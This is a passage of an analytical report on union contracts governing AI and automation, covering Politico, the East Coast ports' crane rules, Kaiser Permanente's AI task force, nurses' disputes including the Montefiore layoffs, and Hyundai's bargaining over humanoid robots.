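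News executives say AI changes too quickly for them to commit to rules about it in a multi-year contract. "It's just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up," Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, told CJR after staff there held a one-day strike partly over AI. New York Times managers resist writing human review of AI into the contract, although the paper's editorial principles already require it. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that after the Politico award, the company's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief said they respected the decision but that "we must adapt quickly".

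This is a better argument against fixed rules than against notice, because a notice clause requires nobody to predict what the tools will do.

However, notice periods delay updates. If a publisher updated a summarising tool every month and had to give 60 days' notice of each version, its newsroom would always be two versions behind. A competitor without a union could use the latest version at once. Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues more broadly that union limits on AI-driven productivity will slow the growth of wages and the economy.

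Politico's clause avoids most of this problem because it covers only new tools with a material effect, so a routine update would not restart the 60 days. The clause is harder to apply when an update turns one kind of tool into another, such as when a supplier adds article-writing to a spelling checker. The employer then has to judge whether the change is material, and a cautious one will give notice more often than it needs to. Bargaining may also last longer than 60 days.

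These difficulties don't explain what Politico did in 2024. The Democrats had announced their convention dates more than a year ahead, so Politico could have given notice by 20 June, which would have been early enough. One notice for the tool would also have covered the debate. Politico could have bargained while its engineers were still testing, and the journalists might have caught some of the errors.

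Fast-changing software creates a bigger problem for the union, because an employer can launch a tool without notice, use it for a few months and replace it before an arbitrator rules. Unions could ask for faster hearings, or for employers to suspend a disputed tool until the ruling. Employers would probably want something in return, such as the right to run small trials without notice.

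## East and Gulf Coast ports: limits on automated cranes

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have a stronger clause than the one at Politico, which had to notify its union before launching a new tool. The dockworkers' employers must give notice before buying new equipment, and an arbitrator sets the terms if the two sides cannot agree.

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts. Shipping lines and terminal operators bargain with it jointly as the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX). Their "master contract" covers container work from Maine to Texas, and each port also negotiates local terms. Counts of the workers involved range from 20,000 in Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* to 45,000 in FreightWaves' *ILA breaks off East Coast port contract talks*.

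### Semi-automated and fully automated terminals

At a conventional terminal, crane operators lift containers off the ship, drivers take them to the yard, and other crane operators stack them there to wait for a truck or train. Clerks called checkers record the moves, and mechanics maintain the machines.

A semi-automated terminal keeps most of these jobs but needs fewer yard crane operators. Its rail-mounted gantry cranes, which straddle the stacks and run on tracks, make part of each trip without human input. A worker watching a video feed then lifts or places the container, so one person can look after several cranes. According to Labor Notes, the East Coast had three such terminals in January 2025, one in Bayonne, New Jersey, and two in Virginia. Virginia has used the cranes since 2007 (Angell 2024, *ILA targets rail-mounted gantry cranes amid impasse in port labor talks*).

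A fully automated terminal also replaces the drivers. At the Long Beach Container Terminal in California, driverless vehicles carry the containers and four people can control all 48 yard cranes, LAist reported. The West Coast dockworkers' union estimated that two-thirds of the terminal's longshore jobs had disappeared. The company would not confirm a number, but said the machines create work for mechanics.

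### The strike and the two settlements

The previous East Coast contract barred semi-automated equipment "until both parties agree to workforce protections and staffing levels" (Fortune, 2024). The union accused the terminal company APM of breaking the contract by using a gate in Mobile, Alabama, that processed trucks with digital scans (Maritime Professional, *US Port Strike Throws Spotlight on Big Union Foe*).

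On 1 October 2024 the ILA began its first coastwide strike since 1977, stopping container shipping on the East and Gulf coasts. The strike ended on 3 October, when the employers agreed to raise pay by 62 per cent over six years. The two sides extended the old contract to 15 January 2025 to settle automation separately. The union had therefore already won its raise and could still threaten a second strike over the cranes.

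Talks broke down in November over semi-automated equipment. In December the union's president, Harold Daggett, and his son Dennis, its vice-president, met President-elect Donald Trump, who publicly backed their opposition to automation. The employers and the union reached a deal shortly before the January deadline. Members approved it with 99 per cent in favour, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract*, and the parties signed on 11 March. The contract runs until 30 September 2030.

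The 62 per cent rise applies to experienced workers, whose basic hourly rate goes from $39 to $63. USMX's *Master Contract* sets a lower starting rate for new recruits, $27 at first and $30 from October 2026. They need four years, with at least 800 hours of work in each, to reach the top rate.

### The technology article

Article XI of the contract bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". Taken literally, that ban is narrow, so an employer could argue that it allows Long Beach's yard cranes, because the four people who control the 48 cranes interact with them. It probably would not allow the port's driverless vehicles. Two other rules protect operators more. Employers may not use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, and the operator of any new rail-mounted or rubber-tired yard crane must control its vertical and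 horizontal movement when the crane serves ships and trucks.

For other new technology, the contract lays down a procedure:

1. The employer writes to the local unions and to the two chairs of a joint technology committee, one from each side. The letter must describe the effects on safety and productivity, the proposed staffing, and any new work for each craft. The employer must also certify that it has not yet bought the equipment.
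2. The employer and the local unions have 120 days to negotiate, and the employer may demonstrate the technology for about 30 days in that time.
3. If they fail, the committee has 30 days to resolve the open issues.
4. Anything still unresolved goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The award is due 30 days after the hearing ends, and it is final.

If every stage takes the maximum time allowed, the process lasts 210 days plus the hearing. That is short compared with the years a port takes to order and install cranes, but long for software that is updated monthly. Small changes that affect neither staffing nor working hours can skip the procedure if both chairs agree.

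An arbitrator can approve a machine that the union opposes, so the union does not have a veto. The employer cannot act alone after an impasse, although American labour law would normally allow this.

The contract also lets the union request an independent audit of technology that has been through the procedure. If the auditor finds an operator in breach, the operator must pay $10,000 a day into the local container royalty fund, which pays dockworkers a supplement based on the tonnage they handle. If the operator refuses to acknowledge the breach, the union may withhold labour despite the contract's no-strike clause.

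### Staffing 36 cranes in Norfolk

Under the signed contract, cranes that employers deploy after signing must have at least one operator each while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Existing rail-mounted cranes keep their current staffing, so a worker in Bayonne can still look after several. These terms are less generous than those described in early reports of the January deal, which said that employers would add one job for every semi-automated crane, including cranes already in use.

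The North Berth of Norfolk International Terminals, in Virginia, is the largest test of the rule so far. It will have 36 rail-mounted cranes when the project finishes in spring 2027, according to a port authority statement in The Maritime Executive's *Port of Virginia North Berth Progresses with Arrival of New RTGs* (2026). The table assumes that all 36 are working and that the contract applies to them. For comparison, it also shows how many people they would need at Long Beach's ratio of one person to 12 cranes.

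| What the terminal is doing | Minimum under the contract | Operators for 36 cranes |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a ship and trucks | One per crane | 36 |
| Serving a ship only | Local talks, which the national union and USMX must approve | 9, if they agree on one for every four cranes |
| Serving trucks only | No national minimum, so local talks decide | 9, on the same assumption |
| Either, at Long Beach's ratio | Not applicable | 3 |

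On a day shift with both a ship and trucks to serve, the rule therefore requires 27 more operators than a ratio of one operator to four cranes would. At the top basic rate of $54 an hour from October 2026, the extra operators would cost $11,664 per eight-hour shift before benefits and overtime, or about $2.9 million over 250 such shifts a year. The berth will be able to handle 1.4 million standard 20-foot containers a year, so at full capacity the extra cost would be about $2 per container.

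The rule also affects which cranes an employer buys. If 30 faster cranes could do the work of 36, the terminal would need six fewer cranes, which cost about $4 million each, and six fewer operators. Employers can still use software that helps operators stack containers faster. Disputes over such software go to the committee and then to arbitration.

### The dispute over the Norfolk cranes

The union says that in April 2025, weeks after the signing, its members found new semi-automated cranes being installed at the North Berth without notice. It filed grievances against Virginia International Terminals, the company that runs the port's daily operations. The company replied that it could not comply because its parent, the Virginia Port Authority, was buying and installing the equipment (WHRO's *Labor union sues Port of Virginia, CEO over alleged contract violations* (2025)). State law bars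 Virginia's agencies from negotiating pay and conditions with unions, so the authority had created the company to negotiate with them.

In August 2025 the ILA sued the authority and its chief executive, accusing them of interfering with the contract. A federal judge dismissed the case without prejudice in February 2026, so the union may file again. *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* (Chirls) gives reasons for the dismissal that appear mostly technical, and reports that the judge acknowledged the union's account of the installation. The judge's acknowledgment is not a finding against the port, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case normally assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true.

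No arbitration award under Article XI appears to be public, nor does the outcome of the Norfolk grievances. The port received six more cranes in November 2026.

The authority bought the cranes in 2023, before there was a rule against buying technology ahead of the procedure. That is only a partial defence, because the contract also bars employers from using new technology until the procedure is complete. Even if the union won, the penalty might not deter an operator, since $10,000 a day comes to $3.65 million a year and the cranes cost nearly $150 million. An operator could also argue that audits cover only technology that has completed the procedure, which would exempt anyone who skipped it. The right to stop work is a stronger sanction, but the union can use it only after someone has found a breach.

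### Whether automation makes ports more productive

Employers argue that American ports need new technology to keep up. The Pacific Maritime Association (2022), which represents West Coast port employers, calls automation "the hallmark of the world's most advanced ports". All ten of the largest American ports already use some automation, such as automated gates, according to a Government Accountability Office report that CBS News describes. But few ports anywhere have gone much further. *Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns, 2022), a study for the West Coast union, puts the automated share of the world's container terminal capacity at 4 per cent.

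Flaming and Burns also report that automated ports are 7 to 15 per cent less productive than conventional ones, citing research by the consultancy McKinsey, the International Transport Forum and others. The Pacific Maritime Association says that driverless electric and hybrid vehicles make terminals more efficient and shorten truck turnaround times. The study behind that claim covers only two automated terminals, in Los Angeles and Long Beach, which may differ from their neighbours in size, layout and customers.

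The most balanced source is *Automation and the Future of Dockwork*, a study by Justie, Koonse and colleagues that California commissioned, with the union, the employers and both ports on its panel. It found no clear proof that automated equipment is more productive, safer or cheaper, and little evidence worldwide that large investments in it had paid off. Terminal operators shared the union's doubts about the equipment's efficiency.

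Rail-mounted cranes have a better record of saving land, because they stack containers more densely. USMX (2024) describes a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with traditional equipment and nearly doubled its volume after installing the cranes, and reports that hours worked also nearly doubled. If so, the terminal used about as much labour per container as before, and the gain came from fitting more containers into the yard. The 2025 contract allows that gain, since it lets ports install the cranes if they staff them.

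### The West Coast bargain

The West Coast has a separate union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which in 2008 accepted the employers' right to automate. Its contract acknowledges that "robotics and other technologies will replace a certain number of equipment operators", according to a letter from the Pacific Maritime Association (2019). In return the union got training, a guarantee of 40 hours' pay a week, and more of the maintenance and repair work.

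A pay guarantee protects current workers, but the number of jobs could still shrink as they retire. LAist reported that, because of the guarantee, no union dockworker lost a job to automation at the two West Coast terminals in 2020 and 2021. A rule of one operator per crane protects the jobs themselves, including those of people not yet hired.

*Terminal Automation in Southern California*, the employers' study by Nacht and Henry (2022), found that paid hours rose 31.5 per cent at the two automated terminals between 2015 and 2021, against 13.9 per cent at the others. Flaming and Burns estimated that automation eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year at the same two terminals in 2020 and 2021. At 2,000 hours a job, that is about 6 per cent of the 19.5 million hours dockworkers work at the two ports in a typical year.

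Both results can be true. Suppose a terminal uses one hour of labour per container and handles a million containers a year. If automation cuts the labour to 0.7 hours per container and volume grows to 1.8 million containers, total hours rise from 1 million to 1.26 million. Without automation, the same cargo would have needed 1.8 million hours. The dispute is over whether the terminal would have attracted that cargo anyway, and whether it took some of it from neighbouring terminals whose workers lost hours. The employers' dates are also a problem for their case. They treat 2015 as the last year before automation, but Justie and colleagues date the first automated equipment in Los Angeles to 2014, and 2021 was a boom year for imports.

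The right to automate has led to little automation. Three of the 12 terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach use some automation, and union pressure has slowed further projects to a "snail's pace", according to the Journal of Commerce (2026). Port officials expect a terminal that wants to automate to have the union's support. The ILWU also uses arbitration to claim the work that new technology creates. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that applying certain yard-planning codes at a Los Angeles terminal was work for the union's clerks (ILWU Local 63).

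### Why the union won, and who pays

The ILA could stop nearly all container traffic on two coasts at once. The same contract covered neighboring ports, so a shipping line could not avoid the strike by switching between them, whereas Amazon can send orders to another warehouse during a strike at one. The threat of replacing workers with automated cranes was also weak, because a port that ordered cranes during the strike would have waited years for them.

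Politicians also helped the union. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets a president ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days, but Joe Biden declined to do so despite pressure from business groups. Trump's support for the union then made it less likely that his administration would intervene against a second strike.

The employers may also have given up little that they wanted in the near term. USMX said it was seeking only equipment the old contract already allowed, and the evidence for full automation was weak, so terminals had little reason to fight for it. After years of supply-chain trouble, employers had "no appetite" for another disruption, according to SupplyChainBrain. They agreed to a raise almost twice the 32 per cent in the West Coast contract.

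Terminal operators and shipping lines initially pay for the extra crane operators, but can try to pass the cost on to importers and, through them, to shoppers. Few shoppers would notice an extra $2 a container. Dockworkers already receive far more than that per container through royalties, which the union first won in 1960 as compensation for the jobs that containers eliminated. Two of these royalties, at $1 a ton each, fund the workers' annual supplement, so a container with ten tons of cargo can bring in $20. The old contract let employers keep half of the money above a tonnage limit, but the new one does not.

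The staffing rule could do more harm if employers respond by investing less, which would leave ports with less capacity and dockworkers with fewer hours. The Norfolk project is not evidence either way, because the port authority ordered its cranes about two years before the rule existed.

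## Kaiser Permanente: a joint task force on AI

In 2025, Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care organisation, and a group of its unions agreed to set up a joint committee on AI. The committee can discuss Kaiser's plans and make recommendations, but Kaiser makes the decisions. Unlike the joint technology committee at the East Coast ports, it has no arbitrator to decide what its members cannot settle.

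Joint technology committees suit AI because managers and worker representatives meet while a contract is in force, so they can discuss tools that did not exist when the two sides signed it. But unless the contract provides a way to resolve disagreements, management can listen to the union's objections and go ahead anyway.

Kaiser is a not-for-profit that insures 12.9 million people and runs the hospitals and clinics that treat them. About 62,000 of its more than 240,000 employees, including nurses, technicians and service staff, belong to unions in the Alliance of Health Care Unions. In 1997, after several strikes, Kaiser and its unions formed a partnership. One of its first results was an agreement that protects workers against layoffs when Kaiser restructures or brings in new technology. Since 2005 Kaiser has also had "unit-based teams", in which a department's staff and managers meet regularly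 to improve how it works. There are now more than 3,500.

The fullest account of the AI talks is *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026). In late 2024 Thomas Kochan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) advised the Alliance, and then a joint committee of union leaders and managers, to create a separate subgroup on AI, which they did. From April 2025 the researchers only observed, apart from one repeat of Kochan's earlier presentation. They sat in on the unions' private meetings but not on management's, and both sides could comment on a draft. The report is therefore detailed, but it partly evaluates the researchers' own advice and covers the unions' reasoning better than Kaiser's.

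### Interest-based bargaining

In most contract talks, each side states a position and then trades concessions. A union might ask for 180 days' notice of new technology, the employer might offer 30, and they might settle on 90. In interest-based bargaining, each side first explains why it wants something, and then they look for an arrangement that meets both sides' needs.

The facilitators at Kaiser used the textbook example of two people who both demand an orange. The obvious compromise is to cut it in half. If one wants the juice and the other wants the peel for a cake, each can have all of what they want, but they will only find this out by asking.

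In bargaining over AI, as in the example of the orange, both sides can sometimes get what they want. A union may want a say over a tool because it fears the tool will be clumsy, and the employer may refuse because it wants to move fast. Testing the tool with staff before buying it could satisfy both, since a tool that staff cannot use takes longer to introduce. The method helps less when one side's gain is the other's loss, as is mostly the case with a pay rise.

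The AI subgroup had 17 union and 17 management representatives and two facilitators. It met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days each time, and talked for more than 150 hours in all. Members heard from doctors, academics and a teachers' union that works with AI companies, and some used ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to sort the two sides' interests into groups.

Both sides wanted better care for patients. Managers talked most about speed, while the unions worried about monitoring, professional judgement, and jobs that might change so much that they were no longer covered by the same union. The unions repeatedly asked for an inventory of the AI Kaiser already used. Managers replied that this might not be feasible, partly because Kaiser's regions buy much of their own technology.

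Interest-based bargaining depends on people stating their real reasons, and not everyone did. Some managers told the researchers privately that they saw little value in Kaiser's existing joint committees, but they did not press the point during bargaining. Few of the managers present chose Kaiser's technology, so union members wondered who did.

### When workers join a decision

The main disagreement was over the meaning of "inception". The unions wanted workers involved from the moment Kaiser defined the problem it wanted to solve. Some managers thought workers could realistically be involved only once Kaiser had chosen a tool and was planning how to introduce it.

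Suppose patients wait too long on the phone to book appointments. Under the unions' approach, call-centre staff would help work out why. They might explain that the booking system makes them type the same details twice, and Kaiser might then fix the form instead of buying AI. Under the managers' approach, staff would get involved only after Kaiser had bought an automated phone assistant, and could influence little beyond the training and the timetable.

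Managers objected to the unions' version because negotiations with suppliers are often confidential, judging a product can take specialist knowledge, and union representatives have limited time. One manager warned that ideas and pilots start in so many places that a promise to involve workers "at inception" would lead to constant grievances over whether Kaiser had involved them early enough. The unions answered that late involvement caused the delays managers complained of, and described tools Kaiser had bought before asking the people who would use them. Kaiser's vice-president for AI, Daniel Yang, had told the subgroup to define the problem before choosing a solution, which supports the unions' case.

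The final text, which UNAC/UHCP, the largest Alliance union, published in *AI and Technology* (2026), does not use the word. It commits Kaiser to incorporating employee input into the "AI and technology lifecycle", which "may include" identifying problems and designing solutions. The unions got the early stages mentioned, but without a duty on Kaiser that a union could easily enforce. The MIT report's executive summary, which the AI model Claude drafted and the researchers edited, leaves out the "may" and so makes the promise look firmer than it is.

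Even so, the agreement lets union leaders at least ask, through the task force, which problems Kaiser would like software to solve. American law imposes no general duty on employers to discuss this.

### The task force and the teams

The task force has five members from each side and covers initiatives that affect two or more of Kaiser's regional markets. Its members share information about planned technology, discuss it, identify training needs and make recommendations. They can invite outside experts and raise the use of AI in hiring, performance reviews and discipline. A drafting note left in the published text shows that negotiators moved those three topics from the section on ethical use to the list of topics the task force may discuss.

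The unit-based teams are meant to supply ideas from frontline staff. Kaiser agreed to train them in innovation and to improve the database that records their projects, so that a clinic in Oregon can see what a clinic in Georgia has tried. The older protection against layoffs may help, because people are more willing to point out where software could save labour if they will not lose their jobs as a result.

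The subgroup never settled how ideas would get from the teams to the task force. If each of the 3,500 teams proposed one idea a year, 14 would arrive every working day, far too many for ten senior people to consider. Members thought of using the partnership's regional councils to sort the ideas, but found the councils overloaded and too different from one another, and left the question to the task force.

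### Veto, job guarantee or arbitration

The agreement does not give the unions a veto. Five union members on the task force can oppose a tool, but the task force only makes recommendations. The text has no rule for breaking a tie because no decision depends on a vote.

The agreed text also contains no new job guarantee. It refers to the older layoff protections, which are one reason the subgroup spent little time on job losses. UFCW Local 400 (2026), an Alliance union, told its members that it had secured a commitment that AI would "support—not replace—workers", but the text has no such promise. It describes AI as a tool that should complement clinical judgement and professional practice, with human evaluation and the ability to intervene "as appropriate". The phrase "as appropriate" replaced a more specific union proposal. The unions had wanted to protect workers who overrode an AI recommendation,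 including those without a professional licence. Managers argued that the law already makes licensed staff responsible for their decisions.

The unions did get a narrow right to be told by Kaiser, "per local practice", about any new AI that will monitor productivity or performance, and they can pursue a breach under their local contracts. The text sets no number of days' notice, unlike Politico's clause. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the preamble, which contains this promise and the statements of values, "does not establish clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails".

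Suppose Kaiser wants software that times how long medical assistants spend with each patient in California and Oregon.

| Stage | What the AI agreement requires | What the union can do if it objects |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser considers buying it | Discussion in the task force, since it affects two markets | Recommend against it |
| Kaiser starts using it to measure performance | Notice, following local practice | File a grievance if there was no notice, and bargain locally |
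| Kaiser disciplines someone over the figures | Nothing specific | Use the local contract's ordinary rules on discipline |
| Kaiser needs fewer assistants | Nothing new | Rely on the older layoff protections |

Under the agreement, discussion in the task force does not replace local notice and bargaining, so the ordinary duty to bargain still applies. For monitoring software, that duty may be more useful to the unions than any of the agreement's AI provisions.

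### The strikes over pay

Both sides had approved the AI agreement by 22 August 2025, but the pay talks went badly. The national contract expired on 30 September. In October some 45,000 workers struck for five days, according to OPB's *Northwest Kaiser staff reach tentative deal after months of negotiations* (2026). Kaiser offered 21.5 per cent over four years that month and did not raise its offer. The unions say Kaiser withdrew from national bargaining on 15 December, and in February it announced that it would bargain only with local unions individually.

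About 31,000 nurses and other staff in California and Hawaii, members of UNAC/UHCP, went on strike for four weeks from late January. Those who stayed out for the whole strike lost nearly 8 per cent of a year's pay. Newsday (2026) reported that the union ended the strike citing "significant movement at the bargaining table", but it accepted the 21.5 per cent. The union lists staffing protections among the gains in its new contracts. Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) puts average wage growth at 30 per cent once step increases and other factors are included.

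In March the two sides added the AI agreement to all 52 local contracts. Kochan and colleagues praise them for honouring it after such a bitter dispute, though another possible explanation is that it committed Kaiser to very little. Adding it to the local contracts may still have made it easier to enforce. OFNHP (2026), the Alliance union in Oregon and south-west Washington, told members that having more national terms in its local contract would let it file grievances over them. An arbitrator could presumably order Kaiser to hold meetings it had promised, but would find it hard to enforce a statement that AI should preserve the "human touch".

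Kochan and colleagues argue that positional bargaining could not have produced this agreement. That is plausible for the teams and the task force, which build on the partnership, but the researchers have no comparison case. On the point that divided them most, the two sides agreed after 150 hours of discussion on a phrase that each could interpret in its own way. The Hollywood unions, which bargained mainly from positions and went on strike, won narrower terms that an arbitrator can apply.

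### What the task force has done

Kaiser and the Alliance promised to set up the task force within 120 days of ratification. The largest union ratified in March 2026 and Kaiser announced the full set of ratifications on 16 April, so the deadline fell between mid-July and mid-August. In July, Kochan and colleagues still described launching the task force as a next step. They urged Kaiser to include executives who decide on technology purchases in the task force. They left open how to include the Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, a separate group whose members will use many of the same tools.

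There appears to be no public account of a task force meeting or recommendation. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* (late September 2026) reports that Kaiser is upgrading the database of team projects. It also describes the task force as setting AI strategy for the whole organisation, but the agreement doesn't give it that much power. The two sides also agreed to meet within 90 days of ratification to "reconstitute" the partnership.

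### Nurses who oppose AI more directly

Mental health workers in the National Union of Healthcare Workers, which is not in the Alliance, held a one-day strike at Kaiser in Northern California on 18 March 2026, partly over AI. Pleasanton Weekly (2026) reported both the strike and the Alliance members' ratification of their contract. The strikers' complaint about AI concerns triage, the process of deciding how urgently a patient needs help and from whom. *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) reports that workers blame dangerous delays and missed diagnoses on fewer triage staff and more automated systems.

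In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), Kaiser's call-centre nurses say that monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of safety. *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns* (Vinasco, 2026) reports that in September the California Nurses Association called pickets at Kaiser sites over short staffing and AI. The association is an affiliate of National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses. These are workers' accounts and do not measure how often the tools harm patients, but they describe Kaiser during the months when it was meant to be launching the task force.

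The same association reached a contract with the University of California in November 2025 for more than 25,000 nurses. A member of its bargaining team told MyNewsLA that the deal ensured "safeguards on artificial intelligence". The California Nurses Association's *Tentative Agreement Reached* also lists a rule that patient safety and nurses' professional judgement must guide "floating", which means sending a nurse to work in a different unit. If the university used software to decide which nurses to move, the rule would apply to those decisions too, even though it doesn't mention AI.

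The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reported that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh won terms on AI in autumn 2026. The largest test of such bargaining so far was in New York City, where nurses held the city's biggest nursing strike in decades in January and February 2026. Peltz (2026) reported that the settlement at NewYork-Presbyterian covered more than 4,000 nurses and included AI safeguards and raises of just over 12 per cent over three years.

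Hospitals have several reasons to resist such terms. AI that writes notes and handles paperwork could give nurses more time with patients, and a long approval process delays that benefit. Managers at Kaiser feared falling behind competitors, and rising costs give every hospital a reason to look for savings. Hospitals can also point out that a nurse's licence already requires independent judgement. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about a tool that suggests a treatment, but it does not protect a nurse who must handle calls too fast to question the suggestion, or one whose job the hospital eliminates.

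### Twelve jobs at Montefiore

After the New York strike, Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, agreed to meet with the New York State Nurses Association to discuss ways to avoid the impact if AI reduces staffing or undermines patient care. It also agreed not to require nurses to use AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions. The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026) covers a later dispute.

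On 28 May 2026 Montefiore told 12 registered nurses that their jobs would end on 12 July. The nurses worked in utilisation review, checking that the hospital had coded patients' treatment so that insurers would pay for it. Montefiore gave the work to Datavant, a contractor that Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) describes as known for heavy use of AI. The union filed a grievance because the hospital issued the layoff notice without first holding the meeting. It has since filed another because nurses suspect managers are doing some of the work that the contract reserves for union members.

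Montefiore calls the tool a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process", and its executives say they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses. If the clause applies only to AI, the hospital may argue that nobody has shown that AI replaced the nurses. An arbitrator could reply that Montefiore chose the contractor and can ask it. Otherwise, any employer could avoid an AI clause by buying the service and not asking how it works. A clause that required the hospital to find out what technology a contractor uses and tell the union before signing would prevent this.

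The paperwork defence is stronger against the rule on clinical decisions than against the duty to meet, which covers reduced staffing as well as patient care. No arbitrator appears to have ruled on either grievance.

The union also has an argument that does not depend on AI. If Datavant's staff do much of the reviewing, the case resembles the contracting-out in *Fibreboard*, and Montefiore may have had to bargain over the decision. The union's claim is much less certain if software does the reviewing.

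*Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026), published by the World Socialist Web Site, which opposes the union's leadership from the left, argues that the contract never gave nurses meaningful protection against losing jobs to AI. A duty to meet does leave the final decision with the hospital. If the 12 nurses had worked at Kaiser under an Alliance contract, the AI task force would probably not have discussed a change at a single hospital, and the nurses would have had to rely on layoff protections their union won decades earlier.

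## Hyundai: strikes, wages and humanoid robots

Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea began bargaining over humanoid robots two years before the company planned to use any. In the summer of 2026 the union went on strike for a total of 60 hours, though more over pay and retirement than over robots. Hyundai promised to inform the union about robots and discuss them with it, a commitment similar to the one Kaiser's unions had accepted.

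The union is a branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union and has 39,638 members, many of them at Hyundai's main factory in Ulsan.

### The plan for Atlas

Hyundai Motor Group, which includes Kia, owns Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the humanoid robot Atlas. The group presented its robot strategy at a trade show in Las Vegas on 5 January 2026, according to Boston Dynamics (2026). It plans to use Atlas at its car factory in the US state of Georgia from 2028, and later at other plants. It also wants to be able to build 30,000 robots a year in the United States by 2028, and to put more than 25,000, including Atlas, into Hyundai and Kia plants, according to Herald Economy's *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*.

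The union represents no one in Georgia, but the group's plan also covers production lines in South Korea. Union members argue that humanoid robots could change how many people those lines need, as Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*.

Robots in Georgia could also hurt workers in Ulsan, even if Hyundai installs none there. Hyundai faces a 15 per cent American tariff, so it already has a reason to make more of its cars in the United States. If robots made that cheaper, a strike in Ulsan would cost the company less, and the union would have to settle for less. This would be an example of the threat effect.

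Management says it needs robots to stay competitive. Hyundai's sales rose 3.4 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, but its operating profit fell 30.8 per cent after the American tariffs. Chinese carmakers are also gaining ground in electric vehicles. A job guarantee could leave the company paying for both the robots and the people whose work they took over, at least until those people retired.

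### What the union asked for

Talks began on 6 May. The union wanted another 149,600 won a month in base pay and a bonus equal to 30 per cent of the previous year's net profit, according to Wiredesk's *Hyundai Motor and union reach tentative wage deal after decade-first full-day strike* (2026). That bonus would have cost more than 3 trillion won, or about 76 million won for each member. The union also asked for a later retirement age, a larger regular bonus, new hiring and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, and brought up the price of the commuter buses.

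The union's demand on technology was for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI". In June it told managers that Hyundai must not use AI to replace workers, and asked for joint discussions on job insecurity. The company answered that existing laws on personal data and AI already gave enough protection, and that it was too early to predict the effect on jobs. The first answer is weak, because a data protection law does not stop an employer from cutting jobs. The second is more reasonable, since nobody had yet run a car plant with thousands of humanoid robots, but the group was confident enough in them to announce how many it would use.

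### The Yellow Envelope Act

The dispute was Hyundai's first since South Korea amended its union law. Parliament passed the amendment in August 2025, and it took effect on 10 March 2026. Koreans call it the Yellow Envelope Act because in 2014 people sent donations in yellow envelopes to car workers whom a court had ordered to pay damages over a strike.

The Act widens the range of lawful strikes. Unions could already strike over their members' pay and conditions, but the courts generally treated restructuring as a matter for management. A labour dispute can now also concern business decisions that affect working conditions. The employment lawyers Sohn and Flemer say these include restructuring and possible office closures under the labour ministry's draft guidelines of December 2025. American law leaves many such decisions to the employer.

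The new wording seems broad enough to cover a robot that takes over jobs on a line in Ulsan. It would be harder to apply to a robot in Georgia, because the union would have to show that the robot affected conditions in South Korea. The 2026 strikes settled neither question because the union was also in dispute over pay, which had always been a lawful reason to strike.

A company now counts as an employer if it has real and specific control over people's working conditions, even if a contractor employs them. The Act also restricts claims for damages over strikes, as 권 (2026) explains in *[이재명 정부 1년]⑥-1 노란봉투법…노사 관계 새 국면*. If a strike is unlawful, courts must set each worker's share of the damages according to their part in it.

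Employers object most to the new definition of an employer. A carmaker may have to bargain with its own union and its contractors' unions at the same time, and business groups warned that the duty to bargain would spread to services far removed from making cars. In June the Ulsan Regional Labor Relations Commission ruled that Hyundai must post notice of a bargaining request from its contractors' workers, which in effect recognised the company as their employer. Financial News (2026) reports that the workers include cafeteria and sales staff as well as production workers. The union that made the request had 1,675 members among these workers, according to Herald Economy's *Ulsan labor panel fails to reach verdict after May 20 first hearing*.

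By then, regional commissions had recognised the main company as an employer in 69 of 80 cases, The Asia Business Daily reports. That recognition can be limited to certain issues. In June, in one of its first appeal rulings, the national commission held that a main company was the employer of a contractor's workers on safety matters. Such a company must discuss accidents with the contractor's union, but does not necessarily have to discuss pay or robots.

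The Supreme Court ruled in May that the shipbuilder Hyundai Heavy Industries did not have to bargain with its contractors' workers. The court applied the old law and noted that the new one could widen the duty to bargain, according to Financial News (2026).

The Act has produced many requests for talks but few agreements. In its first 100 days, 1,161 contractors' unions asked to bargain at 439 workplaces, according to ministry figures in 이 (2026), *노란봉투법 100일…원하청 교섭 본격화, 노사관계 새 시험대*. The government took this as evidence that the flood employers had predicted had not come. The first agreement, between Hyundai Steel and the unions at four of its subsidiaries, covers safety. They reached it on 10 September, only three weeks after their first meeting, which 송 (2026), in *노란봉투법 첫 원·하청 교섭 타결…현대제철 노사 합의*, dates to 20 August.

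### Sixty hours of strikes

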